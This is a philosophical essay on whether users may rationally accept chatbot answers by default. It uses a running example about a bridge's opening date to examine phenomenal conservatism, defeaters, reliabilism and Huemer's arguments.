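# Whether it is rational to accept AI answers by default

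## The question and the concepts it needs

Large language models are computer programs that produce text in reply to text. Many people now use chatbots built on them, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, to find things out. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, describe these models as rivals to search engines for questions that call for understanding and synthesis, and ask on what basis anyone should trust the information they provide. This question belongs to epistemology, the branch of philosophy that deals with knowledge and reasonable belief. Long before chatbots existed, epistemologists argued over older versions of it, such as whether people may trust their eyes, their memories and the word of strangers without first establishing that these are trustworthy.

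The philosopher Michael Huemer holds a view called phenomenal conservatism: if something seems true to a person, that person has at least some justification for believing it, as long as nothing counts against it. Critics reply that the source must be reliable, or that the person must have evidence that it is.

This discussion uses one example throughout. A user asks a chatbot when a little-known bridge opened, and it replies in a fluent sentence that the bridge opened in 1931. She has no other evidence about the date and no specific information about how accurate the chatbot is on such questions, and nothing in the reply seems odd to her. Should she believe that the bridge opened in 1931? A developer faces a related decision when he builds a service that sends customers' questions to a language model and passes on the answers. His policy will affect what many people read and perhaps believe.

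In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus poses the question from the user's perspective, asking whether he should believe what he reads in the chat window without confirmation from another source. He observes that discussions of trust in AI often start instead with the developer's problem of how to design a product that deserves trust. A user cannot redesign the product and can only decide what to make of its answers. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, find that users often lack a principled basis for deciding whether to rely on a particular recommendation.

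### How a language model comes to give an answer

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Millière and Buckner explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* how developers set these weights. In pretraining, the network processes text from websites, books and articles, often trillions of words, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The resulting model can continue text plausibly but is bad at following instructions, so developers train it further, first on examples of suitable replies and then on responses that people have ranked, to make it more helpful, honest and harmless. "Judge" models, which Marchal and colleagues mention, can also do some of the rating by scoring replies against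 written criteria.

When the user asks about the bridge, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, adds a likely one to the text, and repeats the procedure on the longer text until the reply is complete. The year 1931 may be likely because the training text contained the date and the weights now store it in some form, or only because many bridges of that sort date from around then. Some chatbots also search the web and add the pages they retrieve to the text that the model continues. The finished sentence can look the same in all of these cases. The same prompt can also produce different replies, so Vardi and Sedoc begin their tests of a recommendation by giving the model the identical prompt several times.

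We cannot tell from the mechanism alone how often the answers are true. Pretraining rewards next-token prediction, but Millière and Buckner warn against inferring that predicting tokens is therefore all a model does. They call this inference the redescription fallacy. Later training gives the model other functions, and the goal that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system can do.

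### The default rule

The default rule is to accept a model's answers unless one knows of a reason not to.

Accepting an answer means believing it in an ordinary way and acting accordingly, without having to be certain of it. Magnus gives the example of an online shop's website that lists a product as out of stock. He believes it, plans around it, and would tell anyone who asked, although he would not be shocked to learn it was wrong. A user who accepts 1931 in this sense will write it in a photo caption or repeat it to a friend.

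Under the default rule, a reason not to accept the answer may concern the bridge or the chatbot, but it counts only if the user is aware of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* gives the example of widgets that look blue and have a blue light shining on them. Some philosophers say the light itself defeats the belief that the widgets are blue, even if nobody has noticed it, and they typically mean that it keeps the belief from being knowledge. Others say that only the observer's belief that there is a blue light can do this, and they mean that it takes away her justification. The user therefore still follows the default rule if she accepts 1931 without suspecting that the chatbot took the date from a web page about another bridge with the same name.

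Some cases fall in between. The same article retells Gilbert Harman's example of a friend who has gone to Italy but, as a prank, arranges for letters to arrive from San Francisco. The letters lie unopened in a pile of post. They contain a misleading reason to doubt that he is in Italy, and the recipient could read them in a minute. A user who has never read the notice about errors at the foot of a chat window is in much the same position. The default rule as it stands ignores reasons that she could easily have found, but a stricter rule could count them.

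People sometimes confuse the default rule with believing everything. Someone who believes everything will keep believing the answer 1931 after finding a plaque on the bridge dated 1934, whereas someone who follows the default rule will stop. How much a user can accept under the rule depends on what she already knows. If she knows a lot about chatbots' mistakes, she may be able to accept rather little.

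The rule also allows people to check the answers they accept. The user can believe 1931 and still telephone the county archive before she has the date carved in stone, because a mistake there would be expensive. The developer can pass answers on by default and test a sample of them every week. Checking is incompatible with the attitude that the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls unquestioning and describes as "a disposition against deliberating". Magnus concludes that nobody should extend this attitude to chatbots, since any belief in their output ought to rest on reflection. A defender of the default rule can also reject unquestioning trust in chatbots, because someone who never deliberated would miss the reasons for doubt on which the rule depends.

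The default rule is also distinct from phenomenal conservatism, though people may use phenomenal conservatism to defend it. Phenomenal conservatism is a modest thesis about justification, since "at least some" justification may be too little for outright belief. The default rule is a policy of outright acceptance. Anyone who argues from the thesis to the rule has to show that the justification is sufficient, and also that a chatbot's reply makes anything *seem* true to the reader in the required sense. A seeming, or appearance, is an experience in which something strikes one as true. It is distinct from belief, since a stick half under water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight.

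### Justification and defeaters

Justification is what makes a belief reasonable to hold if the aim is to believe what is true. The user might enjoy believing that the bridge opened in 1931, or might win a bet by persuading herself of it, but neither would give her any justification. Justification comes in degrees, and a false belief can be justified. Someone who reads a misprinted date on an official sign, and has no reason to doubt the sign, has a good deal of justification for believing the wrong date.

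A person can have a justification for a belief without holding the belief because of it. *Phenomenal Conservatism*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone who has strong scientific evidence for evolution but believes in it only because a tarot reader vouched for it. This person has a justification for the belief (propositional justification), but the belief as actually held is not justified (it lacks doxastic justification). The same can happen in the bridge example. Suppose the user has a record of the chatbot's past answers that gives her good grounds for trusting it about bridges, but she ignores the record and believes the answer, 1931, because her grandmother was born that year.

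A defeater is a reason that removes or weakens justification one would otherwise have. Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* distinguishes two kinds. One kind, a rebutting defeater, is evidence that the claim itself is false. The plaque with 1934 on it is a rebutting defeater for the user's belief that the bridge opened in 1931.

An undercutting defeater is evidence that the source or ground of a belief is a poor guide to whether the claim is true. In Pollock's example, an ornithologist named Herbert tells him that not all swans are white. Then Simon, whom Pollock regards as very reliable, tells him that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark is no evidence that all swans are white, and Herbert may be right by accident, but his word is no longer a reason to believe the claim. The user would be in a similar position if she discovered that her chatbot gives opening years just as fluently for bridges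 that do not exist. The date 1931 might still be right, but the chatbot's reply would no longer give her a reason to think so.

Defeaters can themselves be defeated. If Simon turns out to have a grudge against Herbert and to be making things up, Herbert's word counts again. Two pieces of evidence can also cancel each other. Pollock imagines someone in a windowless room who hears from one reliable person that it is raining, and then from another, equally reliable, that it is not. With nothing else to go on, he thinks, that person should form no belief about the weather. A user who gets 1931 from one chatbot and 1934 from another, and has no reason to prefer either, is in the same position.

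### What justification depends on

Suppose two users with identical experiences, memories and beliefs ask different chatbots the question and read the same sentence in reply. One chatbot's answer derives from an accurate record in its training text, while the other's is only a plausible year that happens to match. Is one user more justified than the other in believing the answer?

Internalism is the view that justification depends only on the believer's own mental states, so two people with the same mental states have justification for the same beliefs. Externalism is the view that justification may also depend on facts outside the believer's mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* notes that some internalists count everything in a person's mental life as internal, while others count only what the person can access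 by reflection. It also classifies a theory as externalist if it requires both good reasons in the mind and a suitable connection to the outside world, because justification then depends partly on outside facts.

Reliabilism is the externalist view that a belief is justified when the process that produced it yields mostly true beliefs. The required proportion is vague, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) puts it well above one half without requiring perfection.

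Defeaters matter to both internalists and reliabilists. In *Phenomenal Conservatism and the Internalist Intuition* (2006), Huemer, an internalist, states the rival reliabilist view as a principle that applies only to a believer who has no beliefs that count against the claim or against the reliability of the method.

### Reliability in fact and evidence of reliability

People who say "You should not believe a source unless it is reliable" may mean either of two things. They may require reliability in fact, which means that the source produces mostly true answers, whether or not anyone knows it. Or they may require evidence of reliability, which means that the believer has reasons to think the source produces mostly true answers. A user can have either without the other.

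Suppose her chatbot gives the correct opening year for 95 out of every 100 little-known bridges. She installed it this morning, has never tested it and has heard nothing about its record. The chatbot is reliable, but she has no evidence that it is. Laurence BonJour described a purer case of the same kind. Norman is a clairvoyant who is completely reliable under conditions that usually hold, but he has no evidence for or against his having this power. One day it leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York.

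In a variant of the case, the chatbot is right about little-known bridges only 40 times in 100. The user has spent an evening asking it about twenty famous bridges, and it got every date right. An engineer she respects also recommended it. She has decent evidence that the chatbot is reliable, but it is unreliable on the question she is asking. Philosophers use a more extreme example, in which a demon gives people a lifetime of false perceptions that they cannot distinguish from true ones. All their evidence supports trusting their senses, yet their senses are almost always wrong.

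With chatbots, the two can easily differ. Magnus notes that philosophers commonly measure a process's reliability by the proportion of its outputs that are true, and he doubts that a single figure makes sense for a chatbot. The proportion will vary with the chatbot, the topic and the wording of the question, and engineers may change the system between two conversations without the user noticing. A chatbot's good record is therefore weaker evidence of how reliable it will be months later.

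The difference also affects what a critic of the default rule has to defend. A reliabilist can require only reliability in fact. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* explains, externalism allows a person to have a justified belief without being justified in thinking that it is justified. Someone who requires evidence is asking for more premises. When Pollock writes out the full reasoning from Herbert's word to the conclusion about swans, he includes the premise that ornithologists are reliable sources of information about birds, which people ordinarily leave unstated as background. On this view, the user needs a similar premise about chatbots and bridges, and a reason to believe it, whereas the default rule lets her do without one.

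The default rule does not let her ignore evidence that the chatbot is unreliable, since such evidence would be an undercutting defeater. So the default rule and the demand for evidence both allow her to accept 1931 if she has good evidence that the chatbot is reliable and no other reason for doubt, and both forbid it if she has good evidence that the chatbot is unreliable. They disagree when she has no evidence either way, as in the example.

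The developer can get out of that position by taking 200 bridges whose opening dates are on public record, asking the model when each one opened in the words his customers would use, and counting the correct answers. If he chooses obscure bridges, the count will be relevant to the questions his customers are likely to ask. The count gives the customers no evidence of reliability unless he tells them about it.

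## Phenomenal conservatism and the arguments for it

A user who has no evidence about her chatbot's reliability may still defend believing its answer, 1931, by saying that it seems right. This defence helps her only if how things seem can justify a belief. Huemer has argued since 2001 that it can, though he has revised his principle since then.

### The principle in 2001 and 2007

Huemer first set out phenomenal conservatism in his book *Skepticism and the Veil of Perception*. As quoted in a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the principle is that if it seems to someone as if P, that person "thereby has at least prima facie justification for believing that P". Such justification stands unless a defeater removes it. The version most philosophers now discuss comes from *Compassionate Phenomenal Conservatism* (2007), in which Huemer answers BonJour's criticisms. In this version, an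 undefeated seeming gives "at least some degree of justification".

Huemer added the words about degree because seemings can be weak. For example, someone may have a faint memory of locking the back door. On a strict reading of the 2001 version, she is justified in believing that she locked it unless she has a reason for doubt. On the 2007 version, the memory gives her a little justification, perhaps too little for belief. Huemer also widened the principle from beliefs that do not rest on other beliefs to justification in general. He credits Michael Tooley, who accepts neither version, with showing him that the principle needed revising.

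The weaker wording makes the default rule harder to defend. Luca Moretti, in *Seemings and Epistemic Justification*, keeps the stronger version but applies it only to clear and firm seemings, and takes Huemer to agree that these are enough for belief. If that is right, a defender of the default rule has to show that a chatbot's answer produces a clear and firm seeming.

Huemer also requires any defeater to rest on appearances, as the blog post *Huemer's Self-Defeat Argument* (2010) notes. A fact that has never appeared to the believer in any way, such as the chatbot's confusion of two bridges, therefore leaves her justification intact.

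### What a seeming is

Huemer counts sensory experiences, apparent memories, introspection and intuitions as seemings. A person may see a squirrel outside the window, seem to remember yesterday's lunch, notice that she is thirsty, or find it obvious that nothing can be completely blue and completely red at once.

Besides illusions like the bent-looking stick, Huemer uses an example from early set theory to distinguish seemings from beliefs. The theory included the assumption that for any condition there is a set of exactly the things that meet it. Most people find this obvious when they first hear it. But a set of all sets that do not contain themselves would contain itself if and only if it did not, so the assumption is false. Huemer knows it is false, but it still seems correct to him.

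A seeming also differs from a disposition to believe. Moretti imagines a psychologist who shows patients the same illusion every day and is no longer at all inclined to believe what she sees, though the illusion still appears to her. A person can also be disposed to believe in life after death only because she wants it, without its seeming true to her. Finally, a seeming can explain a disposition, which it could not do if the two were the same thing. Huemer, for example, is disposed to believe that there is a white cat on the couch because that is how things look to him.

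Most defenders of the principle conclude that a seeming is a distinct kind of experience, which has content that can be true or false and has what the philosopher William Tolhurst calls "the feel of truth". Moretti illustrates this with arithmetic. The claim that 1 + 1 = 2 feels true to anyone who considers it, but someone who merely guesses, correctly, that 854 − 77 = 777 has no such feeling.

Earl Conee and Tooley complain that nobody has analysed this feeling. Michael DePaul doubts that intuitions, memories and perceptions have anything interesting in common. In his article for the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Huemer admits that he cannot define a seeming and does not think anyone can. Instead, he identifies seemings by contrasting examples. Mary believes that the cat is on the couch because she seems to see it there, and Jon believes that x + y = y + x because it is intuitively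 obvious. Sally believes that a court wrongly convicted her son because she cannot bear the alternative. Huemer thinks Mary and Jon plainly have something in common that Sally lacks.

### Why believing something is not enough

Phenomenal conservatism is easy to confuse with doxastic conservatism, the view that merely believing something gives a person some justification for it, if she has no grounds for doubt. Few philosophers accept doxastic conservatism, and a case by Richard Foley shows why. Suppose a user has an old postcard and a neighbour's vague recollection, which together fall just short of justifying the belief that a bridge opened in 1931. She believes it anyway. If believing adds justification, then forming the belief supplies the missing amount and makes the belief justified, which is absurd. Suppose instead that she suddenly seems to remember reading the date in a guidebook.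 This apparent memory could plausibly make up the difference.

Huemer can treat the two cases differently only if beliefs are not seemings. Hanna (2010), in *Against Phenomenal Conservatism*, argues that illusions do not show that beliefs and seemings are distinct. A house may look new to someone who remembers that it is old, and nobody infers from this conflict that memories are not appearances. Belief might likewise be a kind of appearance that sometimes conflicts with others.

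Hanna then describes a belief that behaves exactly like an intuition. He believes that a certain politician is corrupt, but the belief is not on his mind. When he sees her on television, the thought that she is corrupt comes to him unexpectedly. He does not notice that he already believed it, and may take it for a gut feeling. It now seems to him that she is corrupt, and he is aware of no evidence against it, so by Huemer's principle he gains some justification. If his earlier evidence had been just short of sufficient to justify the belief, the belief would now be justified, as in Foley's case. Huemer could add a clause to exclude such beliefs, but Hanna thinks the clause would be ad hoc. By adding it, Huemer would also concede that something beyond the way things seem affects justification.

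In *Evidence Is Seemings*, which draws on his chapters in a 2024 collection, Huemer answers a related objection about irrational beliefs that cause seemings after the person has forgotten the beliefs. He compares this to writing a false diary entry and reading it ten years later with no memory of the day. The reader is justified in believing the entry, however foolish the reasons for writing it. The comparison answers Hanna's case if the old belief produces a new experience, as the diarist's belief produced an entry. If the old belief has merely resurfaced, Huemer has to accept that it supports itself, which he wanted to avoid.

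### Two propositions that seem alike

In *Phenomenal Conservatism and the Internalist Intuition*, Huemer argues against externalism and then extends the argument to support his own principle:

1. Suppose that justification depends partly on something outside the mind, such as the reliability of a method.
2. Then two propositions could seem to someone alike in every respect that bears on whether to believe them, although only one has the outside factor.
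3. She ought then to believe one of them and not the other.
4. Nobody could rationally hold that combination of attitudes.
5. So justification depends only on how things seem.
6. The most natural account of this dependence is that its seeming to someone that P gives her some justification for believing P.

Huemer's example is Susan, a brain in a vat whose sensory experiences are all false. She also has highly reliable clairvoyance, but she has no idea that it is more reliable than her senses. One day she seems to see a dog and also has a clairvoyant experience of a purple unicorn. There is no dog, but the unicorn is real. If reliability determines what she should believe, she should believe in the unicorn and not in the dog. She would then have to admit to herself that the two experiences seem equally trustworthy and that she accepts one and not the other for no apparent reason. Huemer calls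 this admission the Absurd Speech.

An externalist may answer that Susan does have a reason, the reliability of her clairvoyance, but is unaware of it. Huemer then rewords the speech so that Susan says only that she does not *seem* to have a reason. The externalist must now call the speech both true and justified, but Huemer finds it no more rational than before.

Step 5 also excludes some forms of internalism. Suppose Sam feels resentment one day and mistakes it for indignation, then feels real indignation the next day and cannot tell the two feelings apart. His mental states differ, but Huemer thinks he is equally justified on both days in believing that he feels indignation, because things seem the same to him. Other internalists may say that Norman, BonJour's clairvoyant, has an unjustified belief because he lacks evidence about his power. If they still let people trust their eyes without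 such evidence about sight, they too commit Susan to an Absurd Speech. Huemer lets both clairvoyance and sight justify beliefs, but adds that ordinary people know enough about the world to defeat most of the justification that clairvoyance would give them.

The weak point is the move from step 5 to step 6. Someone could agree that only seemings matter and still require two of them, one that P is true and another that its source is reliable. Huemer himself lists how reliable an experience seems among the respects in which two propositions can differ. So the argument does not settle whether it is enough for the bridge user that 1931 seems right when the chatbot seems to her neither reliable nor unreliable. The argument does create some difficulty for the critic. If the appearance of reliability can justify anything by itself, the critic has to explain why other appearances cannot. If it can't,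 it will need support from a further appearance.

Matthew McGrath argues for the principle by elimination. Suppose that P seems true to someone who has no evidence against P and none that the seeming is unreliable. She can believe P, disbelieve it or withhold judgment, and McGrath thinks that only belief is reasonable. Chris Tucker, who also defends phenomenal conservatism, objects that "reasonable" may mean only "coherent". A person who believes Q for no good reason would be incoherent if she denied "Q or R", but that doesn't justify her in believing "Q or R". Moretti replies that new evidence affects the two cases differently. If this person learns that Q is as likely false as true but goes on believing it, coherence still commits her to "Q or R". But if someone learns that her seeming is as likely wrong as right, believing P is no longer reasonable in McGrath's sense, so he must have meant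 justification. Still, a critic who requires evidence of reliability thinks that withholding judgment is the reasonable choice, and McGrath's argument gives her little reason to change her mind.

### The self-defeat argument

Huemer's most disputed argument is meant to show that nobody can justifiably deny the principle. With one step that Moretti's reconstruction makes explicit, it runs:

1. Almost all beliefs rest on how things seem to the believer.
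2. A belief is justified only if what it rests on is a source of justification for it.
3. So if seemings are not a source of justification, no belief is justified.
4. If phenomenal conservatism is false, seemings are not a source of justification.
5. So if phenomenal conservatism is false, no belief is justified, including the belief that it is false.

The opening premise is a psychological claim that people base their beliefs on how things seem to them. Huemer excepts self-deception and leaps of faith, since no critic would say that her own view rests on these. He says that a cat on the couch causes a person to believe it is there only by making it look as if it is there. If things looked the same without a cat, the person would be just as likely to believe there was one. Even a sceptic who refuses to trust her senses does so because the premises of some sceptical argument seem true to her.

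The premise about justification comes from cases like that of the person who believes in evolution because of a tarot reader. Huemer thinks that if rival theories were right, everyone would be in that person's position. Those theories may identify something that *could* justify our beliefs, but he thinks we do not hold our beliefs because of it.

The argument leaves open the possibility that no belief is justified, so strictly it does not establish the principle. BonJour says that if Huemer has no better defence of perception, the result is scepticism. Huemer answers that BonJour's own reasoning then justifies nothing either, since it too rests on what seems true to BonJour. The principle does follow if we add the premise that at least one belief is justified, which Huemer considers the least that anyone in a discussion could assume.

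DePaul complains that Huemer gives too little evidence for the psychological premise. Huemer mainly offers two thought experiments. In the first, a brain in a vat with our experiences would believe what we believe, although its surroundings are entirely different. In the second, a reliable method points to a claim that neither seems true to us nor seems to follow from anything that does, and we would not believe it. Both are plausible, but neither is a study of how people form beliefs. Skene, in *Seemings and the Possibility of Epistemic Justification* (2013), offers a deeper reason for the premise. He argues that to form beliefs as an agent, a person must aim at truth and the avoidance of error and have some means of pursuing both. On his view, seemings are the motives that guide belief towards those aims. This would explain why wishful thinking is not a counterexample, since a wish guides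 belief towards comfort rather than truth.

John DePoe argues that some beliefs rest on acquaintance, a direct awareness of a fact, which is possible only if the fact exists. The course notes *Michael Huemer, Skepticism and the Veil of Perception* also say that a principle of direct acquaintance is not self-defeating. Huemer grants that a theory of acquaintance could allow people to *have* justification for accepting it, but he questions whether their belief rests on acquaintance. Mathematicians accepted the false assumption about sets because it seemed true, and there was no fact for them to be acquainted with. Had it been true, he says, they would have believed it on the same basis. He makes a partial exception for pain, because a pain and its appearance may be the same state, but not for abstract claims such as theories of justification. His reply is strong if true and false intuitions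 have the same basis, but a defender of acquaintance can deny this and say that they only feel alike.

Conee points out that people justifiably believe conclusions that do not themselves seem true. A detective may infer from DNA at the scene that a suspect is guilty, although the suspect does not strike her as guilty. Huemer therefore allows a belief to rest on seemings indirectly. The detective's belief rests on what an investigator saw, a hair on the floor, and on the results others read off an instrument. The amendment keeps the premise defensible but makes it less useful to the bridge user. Conee's doubt extends to beliefs people accept on the word of others, and if her belief in the answer "1931" rests on other beliefs about chatbots, it matters whether those are justified.

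The most vulnerable step is the inference that if the principle is false, no seemings justify beliefs. DePaul and others reply that only some seemings might justify beliefs, so the critic's own beliefs could still be justified. Huemer answers that whatever distinguishes the seemings that justify must then also be part of the reason why people hold the beliefs. Hanna's politician is a direct counterexample to the principle, so it does not challenge any step of the argument. Huemer could say that Hanna's judgment of absurdity is itself a seeming, but Hanna can agree and hold that it is one of those that justify. Tucker and William Lycan, who both support phenomenal conservatism, have distanced themselves from the argument, and Moretti considers it weak. The argument does show that a critic needs to say what her own objections rest on.

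### Scepticism and simplicity

Huemer's argument from scepticism starts from the conviction that people have justified beliefs about physical objects, the past, and right and wrong, which is very hard to explain on most theories. Suppose someone sees her own hand, and a sceptic asks how she can rule out that she is a bodiless soul and that a demon is making her hallucinate. If she must first rule this out using evidence that does not depend on her senses, she will never succeed. On Huemer's principle, she doesn't have to. She is justified in believing her hand is there because it seems to be, until she has a reason to suspect a demon. By the same reasoning, she can trust her memories even if someone suggests that the universe began a moment ago, complete with false memories. If pushing a man in front of a train seems wrong to her, she can trust that judgment too.

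BonJour is less certain than Huemer that a theory should avoid scepticism even if doing so means accepting almost any other drawback. Another worry, raised in the course notes, is that the principle makes philosophy too easy. The philosopher David Lewis, for example, held that other possible worlds exist as concretely as ours. If this seemed true to him, the principle gave him some justification for believing it before he offered any argument. Phenomenal conservatism is also not the only way to avoid scepticism. A reliabilist can say that if sight is reliable, the woman's belief that she has a hand is justified whether or not she can rule out the demon.

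The argument from simplicity starts from the premise that simplicity and unity count in favour of a theory. Phenomenal conservatism uses a single principle to explain perceptual, moral, mathematical and memory beliefs, as well as beliefs about one's own and other minds. Huemer thinks no other plausible theory explains so much so simply. Chudnoff notes in a review of *Seemings and Justification* (2013) that Jim Pryor defended a similar thesis for perceptual experience alone.

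How much unity this provides depends on whether seemings form a single kind. T. Ryan Byerly suggests that the word may cover quite different states. Blake McAllister replies that a unified account of seemings is preferable because it is simpler. That may be a fair reply to Byerly, but it weakens the argument from simplicity, because part of the unity counted in the theory's favour would then be an assumption. Reliabilism also has a single principle for all these beliefs, so simplicity alone does not decide between the two theories.

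### Careless judgement

If every seeming justifies belief, a hasty glance seems to count as much as a careful look. BonJour avoids this result for intuitions by requiring that a person first consider the claim with reasonable care. Huemer's principle has no such requirement, and he says that even a cursory glance gives some justification unless something defeats it. In practice something usually does, because we have good reason to think carelessness leads to error.

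To show that the requirement is not basic, he imagines people who discover that the longer they think before making an intuitive judgment, the more often they are wrong. They would have reason to require haste. A fundamental theory of justification should hold in their world as well as ours, so he thinks it should mention neither care nor haste. On his view, facts about which habits cause mistakes affect justification through what people have reason to believe about those habits.

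Phenomenal conservatism is stricter than it first appears. Huemer says that careless beliefs are typically ill-justified because we are justified in believing that carelessness is unreliable, and he does not require the careless person to be thinking about this at the time. A user who skims a reply and misreads 1937 as 1931 has a defeater for her belief if she has ample reason to know that skimming causes misreadings, even if no doubt crossed her mind.

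### Evidence as seemings

Huemer's principle implies that seemings are one source of justification. In *Evidence Is Seemings*, he makes the stronger claim that *all* justification for belief comes from seemings, and uses "evidence" for whatever confers justification. The piece grew out of a debate with Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, who argued the opposite side.

She objects that people justifiably hold many remembered beliefs although they have forgotten how they learned them and have no relevant seeming. Huemer replies that people need evidence only to acquire a belief. They may keep it without any, as long as their memory works normally and they meet no evidence against it. On his view, a user who accepted a chatbot's answer of 1931 last spring may go on believing it after forgetting where it came from.

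This is surprisingly close to doxastic conservatism. Huemer can say that the old belief is not evidence, so it cannot be added to a postcard and a neighbour's recollection to make the evidence sufficient. But the believer in Foley's case still seems to be justified in holding her belief by the next morning, unless Huemer also requires that it was justified when she formed it.

Another objection uses probability. Two lines may look equally long, yet in continuous space the probability beforehand that they have *exactly* the same length is zero. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis h after evidence e as

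P(h | e) = P(h) × P(e | h) / P(e).

If P(h), the probability that the lines are exactly equal, is zero and P(e), the probability that they look exactly equal, is not, then P(h | e) is also zero. The appearance would then be no evidence that the lines are exactly equal, even though they seem to be and nothing defeats that appearance. Huemer replies that space might not be continuous, so P(h) may be above zero. He also denies that lines ever look exactly equal to humans, who can see only that they are about the same length. For a being with perfectly precise sight, P(e) would also be zero, and the formula would not apply.

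### How far some justification goes

Huemer calls trust in appearances a rational starting point, but he does not claim that appearances are usually right, and he grants that the whole world could be different from how it appears. In a world where appearances are mostly misleading, someone could follow his principle perfectly and be wrong about nearly everything. BonJour also demands a reason to think that beliefs formed this way are likely to be true.

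The principle also does not imply that people may act on whatever seems true to them. Tooley imagines a man to whom it seems true that he should kill everyone outside his religion. Huemer accepts that the man would have some justification for this belief if nothing counted against it, just as someone could for a sudden impression of the day a tree was planted. He adds that any real person knows plenty that would defeat that justification. More important for ordinary cases, he says that a belief with grave consequences may call for more justification and more investigation before anyone acts on it.

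## What a chatbot's answer makes seem true

According to phenomenal conservatism, what seems true to a person justifies her beliefs. But reading a chatbot's answer does not by itself make the answer seem true. A user can understand every word of "The bridge opened in 1931" without its striking her as true, as she might when reading a novel. Anyone who uses the principle to defend accepting the answer must therefore first say what seems true to the user when she reads it.

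### From the screen to the bridge

There are four candidates:

1. The screen shows the words "The bridge opened in 1931".
2. The chatbot says that the bridge opened in 1931.
3. The bridge opened in 1931.
4. The chatbot is a good source on bridges.

She sees the words, and nothing suggests that she has misread them, so the principle directly supports her belief that they are there. To believe that the chatbot says the bridge opened in 1931, she must also understand the sentence and take it as a reply to her question, which a practised reader does without effort. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues argue in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* that chatbot replies look like testimony but are not. If so, the chatbot does not say things in the full sense that a person does. That matters little here, because "says" can simply mean that the reply contains a sentence with that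 meaning.

Neither belief is about the bridge, and the reply could contain the same sentence even if the date were wrong. In *Liberal Fundamentalism and its Rivals*, Graham separates the principle for this step from the one for perception, which covers visible properties of objects. The principle for this step is that understanding what a speaker presents as true gives the hearer justification for believing it. He counts Huemer among the philosophers who accept the principle about perception but not the one about speakers. On their view, a hearer needs a further premise, like the one about ornithologists in Pollock's swan example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives a general version of this premise, that most people tend to say true things. For the bridge user, the premise is roughly the fourth candidate, that the chatbot is a good source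 on bridges.

Huemer's principle might make this premise unnecessary. It applies to anything that seems true, so if the date itself seemed true to her when she read the reply, she would have some justification for believing it, whatever she thought about chatbots. Whether the date does seem true to her depends on what she already knows.

### A reader with no opinion and an engineer

Suppose the user had seen a list of the years from 1925 to 1934 before she asked. None would have stood out. After the reply, 1931 does, but it would stop standing out if she learned that a fault had made the chatbot pick a year at random. The stick in water, by contrast, still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. Perhaps not every seeming survives such a discovery, but the comparison suggests that the date never seemed true to her on its own, and at most seemed true *given the reply*.

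She may still say "It seems to me that it opened in 1931". Smithies, in *On the Global Ambitions of Phenomenal Conservatism*, warns that this phrase is a poor guide because people also use it to report judgments. He thinks an experience can justify a belief without needing justification itself only if it has "presentational force", the quality that distinguishes seeing a tree from picturing one or judging that one is there. He thinks only perception and memories of perceiving have this quality. If he is right, a chatbot's reply cannot make a historical date seem true in the required sense.

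Huemer's list of seemings is longer, but he too has doubts about dates. Peter Markie had objected that it might seem to someone, for no apparent reason, that a walnut tree was planted on April 24, 1914. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Huemer replies in part that such an experience is very hard to imagine, and asks whether a human being could have it. A defender of the default rule who accepts this reply cannot easily claim that the opening dates of unfamiliar bridges regularly seem true to readers.

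Some users do have the required seeming. If the user once saw the date in a guidebook, the reply may jog her memory, so that she now seems to remember it. Phenomenal conservatism then directly supports believing that the date is 1931, and the chatbot has only reminded her of it.

An engineer who reads the same reply may have the opposite reaction. She has seen a photograph of the bridge and recognised its girders as wrought iron, which builders had largely abandoned by 1931. The answer looks wrong to her before she has worked out why. Tucker describes a similar difference between himself and a stranger when both look at his wife. Their visual images may be exactly alike, but it seems obvious to him that she is his wife, while the stranger has no idea who she is. The engineer and the other user likewise see the same words, but different things seem true to them. The engineer has some justification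 for rejecting the answer, even if it turns out to be correct because the county moved an old bridge to the site and reopened it in 1931.

In March 2023, ChatGPT told Heersmink or a colleague that Leonardo da Vinci painted the *Mona Lisa* in 1815. Anyone who knows that Leonardo died in 1519 will see the mistake. A reader who knows nothing about him will notice nothing wrong, but the date need not seem true to her either. Under the default rule, she should still accept the answer, but phenomenal conservatism requires that it seem true to her.

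### An explanation that looks valid

Suppose another user asks the chatbot how it arrived at 1931. It replies that the town has held a bridge fair every year since the opening, with the first on opening day, and that the 79th took place in 2010. It concludes that the bridge opened in 1931, because 2010 − 79 = 1931. This looks right to her, but if the first fair had been in 1931, the 79th would have been in 2009. The premises imply that the bridge opened in 1932.

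An inferential seeming is the experience of a conclusion seeming to follow from its premises. Chudnoff's *Inferential Seemings* introduces the idea with a textbook proof of the formula for the number of ways to choose r items from n. A reader who sees how the last step follows has an inferential seeming about that step. A reader who finds the step obscure but accepts it to keep up does not, and may be relying partly on the textbook author's word. Likewise, a user who goes along with a chatbot's explanation without following it is just accepting more of the chatbot's statements.

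Chudnoff adds that a conclusion can seem to follow without seeming true itself. For example, algebra shows that there are as many ways to choose 3 things from 10 as to choose 7 (120). Someone can follow the algebra and still not see why the result is true until she notices that choosing 3 things to keep is the same as choosing 7 to leave behind.

Huemer uses inferential seemings to explain how one belief can justify another. Moretti (2017), in *Inferential seemings and the problem of reflective awareness*, sets out his theory. Inference justifies a person's belief that P to some degree just in case there is a claim E such that:

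1. Her belief that E is justified to some degree.
2. It seems to her that, in light of E, P is true or probably true.
3. Her justification for E does not depend on her having justification for P.
4. She has no defeater strong enough to remove all her justification for P.
5. Her belief that E causes her belief that P through this seeming, and in the normal way.

Because these conditions do not require E to support P, Tooley and others object that phenomenal conservatism allows beliefs that rest on fallacies to be justified. The user's premises do not support 1931, so according to this objection she is not justified in believing it, even though the theory implies that she can be.

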